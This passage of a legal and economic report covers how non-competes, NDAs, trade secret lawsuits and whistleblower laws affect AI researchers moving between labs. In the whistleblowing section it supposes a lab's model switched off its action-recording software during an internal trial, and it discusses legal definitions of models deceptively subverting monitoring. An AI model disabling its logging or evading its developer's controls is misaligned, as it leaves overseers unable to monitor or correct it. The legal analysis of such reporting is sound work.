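The OECD worked with Bocconi University in Milan to design the first surveys that measure restraints such as non-competes and non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) in the same way across many countries. Between June and September 2025, interviewers surveyed 6,112 companies in 15 countries, and 31,762 private-sector employees in 14 of them answered online questionnaires. NDAs covered about half of employees, and non-competes covered between a fifth and a third, depending on whether the count includes people who were "probably"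 covered.

Many non-competes have little to do with secrets. Between 11% and 27% of employees with no access to confidential information had one, and 31% of companies that used non-competes applied them to all staff. Almost half of workers with a non-compete said they received nothing in return. More than a fifth of workers who had definitely had one at some point said it had stopped them from changing jobs.

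Andrews and colleagues then matched the survey to company accounts from 2022 and 2023. Where non-competes covered 10 percentage points more of the workforce in a country's industry, lagging companies caught up more slowly with the world's most productive ones, and workers moved less readily from weak companies to strong ones. Together, these two links imply labour productivity about 1.9% lower, with roughly 1.6 points from slower catching up and 0.3 from the movement of workers. The estimate was smaller, at about 1.5%, in countries with stricter rules on non-competes, and the link was weaker and less consistent for NDAs.

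The result on catching up is the most relevant to how methods spread between labs, but it is a correlation. Andrews and colleagues adjusted for the size and age of companies, for each country's industries and for how common NDAs were. They could not rule out that some other factor makes an industry both slower to adopt new methods and more likely to use non-competes. For example, companies that fear falling behind might use the clauses more. The data also cover only one short period, so they cannot show whether productivity fell after the clauses spread.

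The surveys are a poor guide to AI labs. The 15 countries include neither the United States nor China, where most leading labs are. The estimates of catching up leave out the top 5% of companies in each industry, which would include frontier labs. At most, the surveys suggest that non-competes make it harder for lagging companies to learn from leading ones.

### Confidentiality agreements that act like non-competes

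Hrdy and Seaman (2024), in *Beyond Trade Secrecy*, argue that a broad NDA can have much the same effect as a non-compete, even though it does not forbid working for a competitor. They examined confidentiality agreements that had come to light in US trade secret lawsuits and found that many covered far more than trade secrets and had no time limit. A researcher who has promised never to use anything she learned about training models may decide it is safest not to train models for anyone else.

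Courts sometimes treat confidentiality clauses as non-competes. In Brown v. TGS Management, a 2020 case unrelated to Evan Brown's, a California appeals court considered a trading firm's contract with a former employee. The contract defined confidential information so broadly that he could hardly have worked in his field again. The court held that the clauses amounted to a non-compete and were void under section 16600. Hrdy and Seaman want courts to apply this approach more generally and treat promises that go beyond trade secrets as restraints on competition, which employers would have to justify.

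Some NDAs do work as non-competes, but they probably don't for leading AI researchers. To enforce an NDA, a lab has to show that someone used or disclosed its information, whereas a non-compete lets it object as soon as a researcher accepts a job with a rival. Labs in California can't rely on non-competes, and their researchers sign NDAs yet often move between rivals, which would not happen if the NDAs worked as non-competes for them. NDAs may restrict a junior researcher who can't afford a dispute more, or someone joining a small start-up with no money for lawyers.

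For most people who leave, an NDA is more likely to affect what they do in the new job than whether they take it. A researcher might avoid work too close to what she did before for a year, or her new employer might keep her away from it. The same kind of contract can limit what she says in public. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind staff protested in November 2026 against a lifelong ban on criticising the company.

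### Compared with ownership rules

An enforceable non-compete plausibly affects an AI researcher's moves more than the rule on first ownership does. In the hold-up example, suppose she can carry 90% of her method's value to a rival in her head, which is realistic for a training trick. By the earlier formula, the lab's share of the gains is only 0.35 higher if it owns the method than if she does. If the lab also has a one-year non-compete, and the method loses half its value to a rival every six months, her outside offer drops from 6.3 to about 1.6 and the lab's share rises by about 2.4. For a finished model, which she can't carry out in her head, ownership matters more and a non-compete adds almost nothing.

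The studies point the same way, though none directly compares non-compete law with ownership rules for AI researchers. The evidence on non-compete law includes a randomised trial and a natural experiment with a proper before-and-after comparison. The only estimate of how an ownership ruling affects job changes comes from Texas and may partly reflect non-compete law.

This applies only where such clauses are valid. Most of the leading American labs are in California, where researchers can join a rival regardless of the ownership rule. In London and China, non-competes can delay a move that ownership rules would allow. A large lab can still hire someone it wants by offering enough pay and waiting for the clause to expire.

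Ownership matters more when a whole team leaves with its technology. In May 2026 Google DeepMind agreed to hire more than 20 researchers from the start-up Contextual AI and pay the company roughly $100 million, partly for a licence to its technology, according to Bloomberg's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026). Hiring the researchers gave DeepMind their skills, but Contextual still owned what they had built. If the researchers had owned it, DeepMind would have had to buy the rights from each of them.

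If Parliament bans non-competes, Britain could provide the missing test of how they affect job moves. Section 39 of the Patents Act would still give employers their staff's inventions, so the ownership rule could not explain any change in how often London researchers leave. Economists would need to count the months people spend out of work between labs as well as the number who move, because employers may replace the banned clauses with longer garden leave.

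## Lawsuits and researcher moves among AI labs

A lab in California can't use a non-compete clause to keep a researcher from joining a rival, but it can sue if she takes its trade secrets. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say companies are turning to these suits because other intellectual property law gives AI little protection. xAI has sued a former engineer and OpenAI, the lab that offered him a job. Apple and OpenAI are suing each other over hardware.

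### xAI v. Li

Xuechen Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first twenty or so engineers and helped train Grok, its main model. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), he had access to components across all its technology. In the summer of 2025 xAI helped him sell about $7 million of his shares, partly because it wanted to keep him. On 25 July, the day the last of the money arrived, he allegedly copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI.

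On his last day, Li signed a certificate that he had returned all company documents. xAI noticed the copying on 11 August during a routine review of security logs. The company says he then admitted, in a handwritten note and in two meetings with his lawyer present, that he had taken the files and tried to hide it. In its complaint, xAI described the files only as "cutting-edge AI technologies" with better features than ChatGPT's. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports a broader accusation that he took the company's entire code base.

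The contract at the centre of the case, the "Employee Confidential Information and Invention Assignment Agreement", covers both ownership and secrecy. It defines confidential information to include inventions, code, know-how and anything non-public that a competitor could use to xAI's disadvantage. This definition is broader than that of a trade secret and would probably cover the result of a risk trial. The duty of secrecy continues after the job ends, and xAI may ask to inspect a former employee's personal devices to check that she has deleted its information.

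xAI made five claims. Two were for breach of contract, one for each document Li had signed. The others were for theft of trade secrets under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, taking computer data without permission under California law, and fraud, because the certificate was allegedly false. None asked the court to decide who owned an invention.

Five days after xAI sued, Judge Rita Lin granted a temporary restraining order, which prevents harm early in a case. Li's lawyer had already conceded that the judge would issue one. *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) barred Li from any role in generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its files. He also could not discuss generative AI with a competitor's staff, suppliers or customers.

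While it lasted, this order restricted Li about as much as a non-compete clause would have, in a state that does not enforce such clauses. The justification was different, since a judge would have no reason to issue an order like this against a researcher who took no files. The order was due to expire after five weeks unless the judge extended it, but OpenAI withdrew its job offer, according to *XAI V. OpenAI* (Tishler, 2026). Li also faced a criminal investigation, which may have influenced OpenAI's decision.

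### xAI v. OpenAI

xAI sued OpenAI itself on 24 September 2025. It alleged that OpenAI had recruited at least eight of its employees to get at its secrets and had encouraged them to steal code (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025) calls this a "hiring spree", in xAI's words).

In its formal answer, OpenAI (2025) denied this and said that people were leaving xAI because of its workload, decisions and Elon Musk's management style. It pointed out that xAI's own founders had come from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. It said that it makes all recruits promise not to bring confidential information from previous employers.

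Under the federal act, a company misappropriates a trade secret if it wrongfully acquires, discloses or uses it. At this stage of a case, a judge assumes the facts alleged are true and asks whether they plausibly amount to a violation. Lin set out her provisional view in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (2026), which discusses the eight employees one at a time.

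| Employee | What xAI alleged | Why it did not make OpenAI liable |
|---|---|---|
| Li | Copied source code while an OpenAI recruiter was messaging him, and disclosed secrets in an interview presentation | Nothing suggested that OpenAI asked for the code or knew the presentation contained secrets, and he never worked there |
| Another engineer | Copied source code the day after accepting OpenAI's offer | Nothing suggested that he used it at OpenAI |
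| A finance executive | Responded with hostility when xAI asked him to sign a certificate | People can have many reasons to be hostile to an employer they are leaving |
| Two employees | Shared xAI information with an unidentified outsider | It may not have been a trade secret, and nothing suggested they shared it for OpenAI's benefit |
| One employee | Tried to get into xAI's information | He failed |
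| Two employees | Left for OpenAI | xAI alleged no specific act by either of them |

On 24 February 2026 Lin dismissed the case but allowed xAI to amend its complaint. Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* (2026) quotes her as saying that xAI might have claims against a couple of its former employees, but not against OpenAI. She was concerned that a company would otherwise risk liability whenever it unknowingly hired someone who had taken files from a previous employer.

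xAI replied that any evidence of encouragement would be in OpenAI's possession, and that it could get it only through discovery, the stage at which each side has to hand over documents. Lin held that xAI needed a plausible case first. She also refused to pause the lawsuit for six months while xAI looked for evidence, because it should have investigated before suing (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026)).

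xAI's new complaint in March concentrated on the presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. On 15 June Lin dismissed the case for good. MLex's *Musk's xAI loses US trade secret case against OpenAI* (2026) quotes her reasoning that asking a candidate about previous work is "a routine part of the hiring process" and does not by itself encourage anyone to reveal secrets. xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

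If the ruling stands, most of the legal risk of a job move falls on the researcher. If the researcher with the cheaper training method explains it at an interview with a rival, her old lab could sue her for disclosing a secret. It could sue the rival only if the rival knew or had reason to know that she was giving away a secret, or later used the method without permission. A careful rival can therefore ask general questions and let her decide what to withhold.

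Tishler, a trade secret lawyer, points out that xAI's early success against Li weakened its case against OpenAI. The restraining order kept Li from starting work at OpenAI, so xAI couldn't argue that he had used its code there. She explains that use is hard to prove even when a researcher does start the new job, because outsiders can't see which code or methods went into training a model. Use of a customer list is easier to spot, since the rival suddenly contacts the company's customers. She suggests looking for signs such as an unexpected jump in a model's abilities or a patent application that reveals the old employer's work. AI labs rarely patent their core methods, so there will usually be no such application.

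This makes it quite possible for a lab to benefit from a stolen method without anyone being able to show it. But if a few departures close together were enough to start discovery, labs could use lawsuits to frighten staff out of leaving, which is what OpenAI accused xAI of doing. California's refusal to accept the inevitable disclosure doctrine reflects the same choice to risk some undetected theft rather than let labs deter staff from leaving. A judge elsewhere in the United States might have inferred more from the similarity between the employees' old and new jobs.

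### Apple v. OpenAI

Apple sued OpenAI, its hardware affiliate io Products and two former Apple employees, Tang Tan and Chang Liu, on 10 July 2026 in the same federal court (Apple, 2026). It alleges that former staff stole trade secrets to help OpenAI enter the consumer device market. The legal questions are the same as in the xAI cases, although Lowenstein Sandler's *Apple's Trade Secret Claims Could Disrupt OpenAI's Hardware Plans* notes that the dispute is not about AI models.

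Apple's claims follow the same pattern. PPC Land's *OpenAI hires 400 ex-Apple staff, now Apple sues over stolen secrets* lists four claims for theft of trade secrets, one against each defendant, and two for breach of contract against Tan and Liu. Although the contract is called an "Intellectual Property Agreement", Apple is suing over its confidentiality promises. Apple also says it wrote to OpenAI in February 2026 to ask what precautions it was taking and never got a reply. If so, the letter could help Apple where xAI failed, because OpenAI would find it harder to say it had no reason to suspect a problem.

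Mark Lemley, co-author of the paper on model weights, told Reuters that hiring hundreds of Apple's employees is legal in California, but that it would be a problem for OpenAI if those employees took confidential documents and OpenAI is using them (Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026)).

OpenAI countersued Apple on 27 November, alleging that Apple obtained confidential information about OpenAI's unreleased devices from an employee who returned to Apple after six months at OpenAI (The Straits Times, *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*, 2026). The employee allegedly copied dozens of documents and presented OpenAI's plans to senior Apple staff, apparently at Apple's request (Hines, *OpenAI fires back at Apple with trade secrets countersuit*, 2026). Proof of such a request would give OpenAI evidence that the new employer itself acted,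 which xAI lacked.

OpenAI also alleges that Apple encourages staff to mix work files with their personal iCloud accounts, which lets Apple accuse almost anyone who leaves of taking its information. Apple denies the claims. Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026) reports that Apple also says OpenAI is under an order to stop using Apple's confidential information. Neither company's claims have been tested at trial.

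The iCloud allegation matters to AI researchers whether or not it is true of Apple. OpenAI similarly complained that xAI employees had to use messaging apps on their own phones for work. An employee who does so may unintentionally leave with company files, and then has to sign a certificate saying that she has none. The practice also weakens the company's own case, because it has to show that it took reasonable steps to protect its secrets.

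### Why nobody argued about ownership

In all three American cases, the employees had worked on their employers' products, and nobody seriously disputed that the employers owned the resulting code and documents. xAI wanted to get its files back and stop OpenAI from using them, and did not need a ruling that it owned them.

There were also few patents to claim. xAI said in its complaint that trade secrets protect "nearly all" of its developments, including model weights, training data, tuning methods and know-how. In DJI v. Insta360, by contrast, the former employer could point to published patents and ask a court to transfer them. A lab whose rivals keep their methods secret has no such patents to point to.

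Ownership still matters because only the owner of a trade secret can sue under the federal act. If a lab's assignment clause had failed, as Stanford's did, a departing researcher might argue that her training method was never the lab's secret. That argument would not cover the lab's weights, training data or code, which are what people are usually accused of taking. The first-ownership rule could therefore decide a case about a weekend project or a single method that a researcher remembers, but it would rarely matter when someone has copied a code base.

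### The same disputes in Germany and China

If Li had worked for a German lab, its case against him would look much the same. German trade secret law implements the EU directive, under which copying an employer's confidential files without permission can be unlawful in itself. The lab would also have the exclusive right to exploit his code. If he had reported a patentable method that the lab had not yet claimed, he would still own it, but section 24 of the Employee Inventions Act would require him to keep it secret.

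The case against the new employer could go differently. Section 12 of the German Trade Secrets Act allows the owner of a secret to seek an injunction against a company whose employee has infringed it, even if the managers knew nothing. But the owner still has to prove an infringement connected with the new job, and German courts have no equivalent of American discovery. If xAI were a German company, it would probably have found it easier to state a claim against OpenAI but just as hard to prove one. It could also have avoided some of the trouble by paying Li to observe a non-compete clause.

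Chinese law gives the former employer more help. Since 2019, if a company shows that a rival had access to its secret and is using substantially the same information, the Anti-Unfair Competition Law has required the rival to prove that it did not infringe. xAI could probably have shown access through its former staff, but it would still have needed evidence of what OpenAI was using.

A Chinese lab could also wait for its rival to apply for patents and then rely on the one-year rule. This is the clearest case in which an ownership rule would change a dispute between labs, but it depends on the rival choosing to patent.

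### How long researchers stay

Lawsuits are a poor guide to how often people move. OpenAI says that 400 people have left Apple to join it, and Apple has sued two of them. Evidence about the others comes mainly from online professional profiles, which people write themselves and do not always update.

SignalFire, an American venture capital firm, published the most widely quoted retention figures in its 2025 *State of Talent Report*. It estimated that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers at OpenAI were about eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI.

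These numbers warrant some caution because SignalFire invests in technology companies, advertises its data to them, and has not published enough for others to repeat the calculation. The two-year retention figures also cover only people hired in 2023 or earlier, when Anthropic was small and its shares were rising quickly.

Even so, the pattern does not fit an explanation based on ownership rules. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are all headquartered in California and subject to the same law, yet their figures differ by up to 16 points. Google DeepMind's largest base is in London, where the employer owns inventions from the start and can enforce a reasonable non-compete, yet its figure is within two points of Anthropic's. Whatever separates Anthropic from Meta matters more than any difference these figures show between California and Britain.

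Retention can also change quickly while the law stays the same, as the steep fall in Google DeepMind's hires relative to its departures shows.

### Researchers who leave together

Many of the leading labs began when a group left an older one. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab the following year with several former colleagues. All of them left their previous employers' code and weights behind and had to build new ones, which investors were willing to fund.

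This fits the earlier point that a team can take a method with it that no single member could. Employer ownership gives the old lab no claim to the members' skill, and to bring a trade secret claim against the whole group, the lab would have to identify what they used.

Researchers also leave to start competing labs in countries where the employer is the first owner of their inventions and non-competes are lawful. Arthur Mensch of Google DeepMind and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix of Meta founded Mistral AI in Paris in April 2023. Lample and Lacroix had worked on Llama, Meta's family of language models. Mistral released its first model that September. French law gave Meta any inventions the two had made in their assigned duties, but most of what they needed was already published or in their heads.

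In December 2024 three researchers who had worked together at Google DeepMind in Zurich left to open an OpenAI office there, and in June 2025 all three moved to Meta. Swiss law gives employers the inventions that staff make as part of their duties and allows non-competes for people who know an employer's secrets, but neither rule prevented these moves.

Such examples show only that groups can leave under these laws. Nobody records the groups that considered leaving but stayed, and those are the groups a restrictive law would affect.

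### Moves between countries

The *Global AI Talent Tracker*, from MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, is the best-known source of data on AI researchers' countries. It covers researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among roughly the top 20% of them, the share working in the United States fell from 59% in 2019 to 42% in 2022, while China's rose from 11% to 28%. Much of that change came from researchers who trained in China and stayed there, so it is little evidence about how many people are leaving American labs.

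A follow-up study by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese researchers working at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. Many of them may have changed employers, since the study tracked which country they worked in, not which company.

Conference papers are becoming less useful for finding AI researchers, because people at the most secretive labs publish least. The profile data that Li, Zheng and colleagues used does not have this problem, but it locates researchers by their employers' headquarters, so it cannot separate those in London from those in California. No public dataset shows how often AI researchers in Britain, France or Switzerland change labs compared with those in California.

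China has also tried to limit foreign travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, for fear that they might reveal confidential information or be detained there. This was guidance, not a published law. The Information, a technology news site, reported soon afterwards that some employees of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, could not travel abroad freely and had given up their passports.

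Restrictions like these would make it harder to interview with a foreign lab or take a job there, no matter who owned the researcher's inventions. A low rate of departures from China to the United States might therefore reflect travel limits, American visa rules or better opportunities at home. The restrictions do not stop anyone from moving between Chinese labs, and the large pay rises 华尔街见闻 described suggest those companies compete hard for staff.

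### How quickly methods reach other labs

Information leaked quickly between companies long before AI. Edwin Mansfield's *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), a survey of 100 American firms, found that rivals usually had detailed information about a new product or process within about a year. It spread partly through staff who changed jobs, and also through suppliers, customers and professional meetings.

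Some AI methods have spread faster. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI kept the training method secret and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. DeepSeek previewed a similar model in November and published the weights and training method of its full version, R1, in January 2025. Google released a reasoning model in December 2024, and Anthropic released one in February 2025. These competing models first appeared two to five months after o1.

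Researchers who had left OpenAI could have helped some of these labs, but they are unlikely to explain DeepSeek's speed. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University's Hoover Institution studied the people behind DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had studied and worked only in China. DeepSeek could draw on years of published research, and o1 showed that the approach worked. Other labs were probably working on similar ideas before OpenAI released o1, so the gap between releases doesn't measure how long it takes to copy a method.

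Labs can also learn from a rival's model without hiring anyone. In distillation, a developer trains a model on another model's answers. Elon Musk admitted in court in 2026 that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, according to Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*. xAI has itself accused OpenAI of learning xAI's secrets by hiring its staff. Distillation transfers some of a model's abilities but not necessarily its developer's training methods, and the rules on employees' inventions don't apply to it.

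Restrictions on researchers may therefore achieve less than they seem to. If other labs often have something similar within five months, a year-long non-compete protects little by the end. It may protect more when the method is a routine improvement that can't be detected in a finished product. Departing researchers probably take improvements of this kind with them most often, and nobody outside the labs can measure how fast these improvements spread.

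### Too few hubs to compare

Most frontier AI research takes place in the San Francisco Bay Area, London, Paris, Beijing and a few other Chinese cities. Of these, only the Bay Area has an employee-vesting rule. It also bans non-competes, has the highest pay and has the most competing labs within driving distance. If its researchers leave their jobs more often, each of these four factors would explain it equally well.

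More data on individual researchers would not solve this. A study of 50,000 people in four hubs could estimate each hub's rate of leaving very precisely, but it would still compare only four places. Even if the law had no effect, the Bay Area would have the highest of the four rates a quarter of the time by chance. Adding Germany, Japan and South Korea would provide more employee-vesting countries, but their labs, languages and job markets differ so much from California's that the law's effect would be hardly any easier to isolate.

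Comparing people who work for the same company in different countries would be better. OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices in London and San Francisco, so an economist with their employment records could hold the employer, its prospects and much of its pay policy constant. The result would still combine the effects of section 39 and British non-competes, and people who choose London may be less inclined to change jobs anyway.

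South Korea's reform of August 2024 comes closer to isolating the effect of ownership, because it changed when employees' inventions pass to their companies but did not change the law on non-competes. Economists could compare researchers at companies whose rules transfer inventions automatically with those at companies without such rules, before and after the reform. But most large Korean employers could already obtain these inventions by giving notice, so the reform may have been too small to affect anyone's decision to leave.

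## Whistleblowing law and cases

When the researcher joined the rival, she knew that her old lab's new model had switched off the software recording its actions during an internal trial. Suppose the lab has told nobody outside, and she thinks a regulator should know. Rules on whether the lab or the employee first owns an invention don't matter here, because a fact about risk is not an invention.

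A researcher's NDA is the main obstacle to reporting a bad test result. xAI's contract, for example, is probably broad enough to cover one. The lab might also claim the result as a trade secret. To counter both, she can rely on laws that treat some reports of wrongdoing or danger as protected disclosures, which means the law shields her from dismissal, lawsuits and other retaliation for making them.

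Whistleblower protections in the United States are spread across more than fifty federal statutes, according to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, and none of them was designed for AI. No general whistleblower law covers private companies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that existing protections are generally stronger for public employees, although private companies build most of the large models.

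### Immunity under US trade secret law

Section 1833(b), in the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter, protects people who reveal trade secrets in order to report a violation of law. Congress added it in 2016 so that companies could not bully whistleblowers by threatening to sue them for theft, as the law firm Troutman explains. The researcher has immunity under all federal and state trade secret law if she meets three conditions:

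- she tells a federal, state or local official, or an attorney;
- she does so in confidence;
- her only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

She may also put the secret in a court filing under seal. Contractors and consultants have the same immunity.

She would have no immunity if she told a journalist, a safety researcher at another organisation or the public. The section covers only liability under trade secret law, so the lab could still sue her for breaking her NDA. American courts often refuse to enforce a contract that would stop someone from reporting a crime, but she could not be sure in advance that a court would do so. The trial also may not have violated any law.

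Employers must mention the immunity in any contract that governs confidential information. A lab can still sue an employee who never received this notice, but it cannot recover its legal fees or exemplary damages, which punish deliberate theft.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) has applied to developers of the most powerful AI models since 1 January 2026. It forbids a "frontier developer" to use a contract or policy that stops certain employees from reporting a catastrophic risk, or to retaliate against them for reporting one. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

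The risk must be that a single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must cause the harm in one of three ways: by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

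Only a "covered employee" can report such a risk under this rule, meaning someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The researcher's job was to make training cheaper, and she came across the log during testing. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that most employees whose work relates to safety are probably covered, but that a court could read the phrase much more narrowly. The definition does not mention former employees.

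California's older whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency or to a superior. SB 53 gave labs new duties, and an employee can report suspected breaches of them under section 1102.5. For example, a developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

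The trial closely resembles one kind of critical safety incident, in which a model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The behaviour does not count if the developer designed the evaluation to elicit it, so the lab had nothing to report if it set up the trial to see whether the model would disable its recorder. If the model did so in a routine test, switching off the recorder might count as deception, and the lab might have broken the law by not reporting it within 15 days.

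The researcher could then report the lab's silence even if she is not a covered employee. She would also have a suspected violation of law to report, which the federal immunity requires. The lab's duty to report incidents may therefore be more useful to someone in her position than the whistleblower clause.

Under SB 53, an employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees. Once she shows that her report contributed to the lab's action, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. This rule is strong protection for employees, but the state's own penalty for retaliation is weak. The Institute for Law & AI puts it at up to $10,000 per violation, while other breaches of the law can cost up to $1 million.

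Developers with revenue above $500 million must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and pass the reports to their directors every quarter. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI could identify only two frontier developers from public information, xAI and OpenAI, and only OpenAI was large enough for these requirements to apply.

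Critics wanted a broader law. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower provisions, although labs often hire contractors to test models for dangers. A supporter of an earlier version, quoted in the San Francisco Public Press article *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, said legislators had narrowed it to certain people and certain kinds of threat. The law also does not cover risks from lawful federal government activity or protect anyone who goes to the public, even in an emergency.

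Nobody outside government yet knows how often people use the law. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymised information about the disclosures his office has reviewed.

### The federal bill

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would protect people who report AI-related violations of federal law or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety. The second protection would help researchers because they would not have to identify a law that the lab had broken.

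According to Legisletter, a site that tracks bills, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would let an employee take a report to Congress, the Justice Department or her own boss, and an employee who lost her job for doing so could get it back with double the lost pay. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee chairman in support of the bill. As of June 2026, it had not left the committee, and its last recorded action was its introduction.

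### The European Union's two directives

The EU protects whistleblowers in two directives, one on trade secrets and one on whistleblowing. Article 5 of the trade secrets directive requires courts to dismiss a claim if the defendant revealed the secret to expose "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" and acted to protect the general public interest. This is wider than the American immunity because it covers misconduct that is not illegal and does not limit whom the defendant may tell. But it is only a defence to a trade secret claim and does not protect the defendant's job.

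The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) protects whistleblowers' jobs. It covers employees, contractors, job applicants and former workers who have reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and concerns a breach of EU law in one of the areas the directive lists. They can report a reasonable suspicion, or a breach that has not happened yet but is very likely to. They can also report acts that are technically legal but defeat the purpose of a rule.

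The researcher could report to a public authority without telling the lab first. She could disclose the breach publicly if the authority took no appropriate action within three months (six in some cases), if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the breach was an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if reporting to the authority would probably be useless or bring retaliation. If she showed that she had reported and then suffered harm, the employer would have to justify its conduct. Under Article 24, no contract, including an NDA, can waive these rights.

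Article 87 of the European Union's *Artificial intelligence act* (2024) applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the AI Act. People who reported such breaches had no automatic protection from retaliation until 2 August 2026 (eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). On that date the European Commission's AI Office also gained the power to investigate providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, get access to a model and fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)).

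The office already had a channel for reports, the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Anyone with a professional connection to a provider can use it to send a report and documents, and to answer follow-up questions, all anonymously.

The researcher's trial result is less certain to count as a breach. Koivula and Koch, who wrote a guide to the AI Act for potential whistleblowers, consider it unclear whether the directive covers risks that arise only from a lab's internal use of a model. She has a stronger case if the lab sells the model in the EU, because providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks.

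The directive also depends on the national laws that implement it, which vary. In 2024 the European Commission reported faults in several countries' laws, including their exemptions from liability. Koivula and Koch warn that countries may be slow to add the AI Act to their own rules. A researcher in Berlin or Paris would need to check the national statute before relying on the directive.

### The United Kingdom, Japan and China

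British law protects a worker who reasonably believes that her report is in the public interest and tends to show one of several listed kinds of wrongdoing or danger. Özen (2026) identifies this public interest test as a distinctive feature of the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which added these rules to employment law. The list includes dangers to anyone's health or safety, even those that break no law. Parliament's latest change to the list, in force since April 2026, added sexual harassment but nothing on AI.

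The danger must have happened, be happening or be likely. In Kraus v Penna a British appeal tribunal read "likely" as more probable than not. On that reading, if the researcher believes that a model which disables its recorder has a one in a hundred chance of causing a disaster, she would have no protected disclosure under this heading. The law is easier to use for a faulty machine that will probably hurt somebody than for a small chance of a very large harm.

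She could tell her employer or a regulator on a government list. The conditions for going to the press are much stricter, except for exceptionally serious matters. Any contract term that would stop her from making a protected disclosure is void. This limits, for example, the lifelong ban on criticism that Google DeepMind staff protested against in November 2026, but the ban still applies to criticism that is not a protected disclosure.

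Japan's amended Whistleblower Protection Act took effect on 1 December 2026. If an employer dismisses or disciplines someone within a year of their report, courts now presume that the report was the reason. Managers who retaliate in this way can go to prison for up to six months, and companies can be fined up to ¥30 million. The amendment also extends protection to freelancers and voids agreements that, without good reason, stop people from reporting.

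These penalties are among the strongest anywhere, but the act covers only breaches of listed laws that carry a criminal penalty or an administrative fine. Japan's main AI law, passed in 2025, has no penalties. The amendment would therefore not help a Japanese researcher who reported that a model had switched off its recorder, unless she could connect the event to another law.

China has no general whistleblower statute. Its Cybersecurity Law lets anyone report conduct that endangers network security and requires the authorities to keep their identity confidential. In 2019 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for rewards and stricter protection for insiders who expose serious violations, and market regulators also offer rewards. None of these measures generally bans retaliation by private employers, so a researcher dismissed for reporting her lab would depend mostly on ordinary labour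 law.

### Dangers that break no law

Whistleblower protection has the same gap in most of these places. The American immunity, California's general statute, the EU whistleblowing directive and the Japanese act all protect only reports of an actual or suspected breach of law. Few rules for AI exist yet, so a lab can discover something alarming about a model without breaking any, and these laws may not protect an employee who reports it.

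Limiting whistleblower protection to reports of a legal breach suits industries with mature regulation, where most serious dangers are already illegal, but AI is not one of those industries. The limit does give employees and courts a fairly definite test. It also keeps someone who merely disagrees with her lab's strategy from revealing its secrets under legal protection, which matters because labs compete on secrets and reasonable researchers can read the same trial result differently.

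SB 53 fills part of the gap, but the Institute for Law & AI points out that a risk to 49 people would fall below its threshold, while New York's whistleblower law covers a danger to a single person. The Institute also notes that California's attorney general, who would receive the report, has no clear mandate to act on a danger if no law has been broken. Protecting the researcher from dismissal is of limited use if the official she reports to cannot act.

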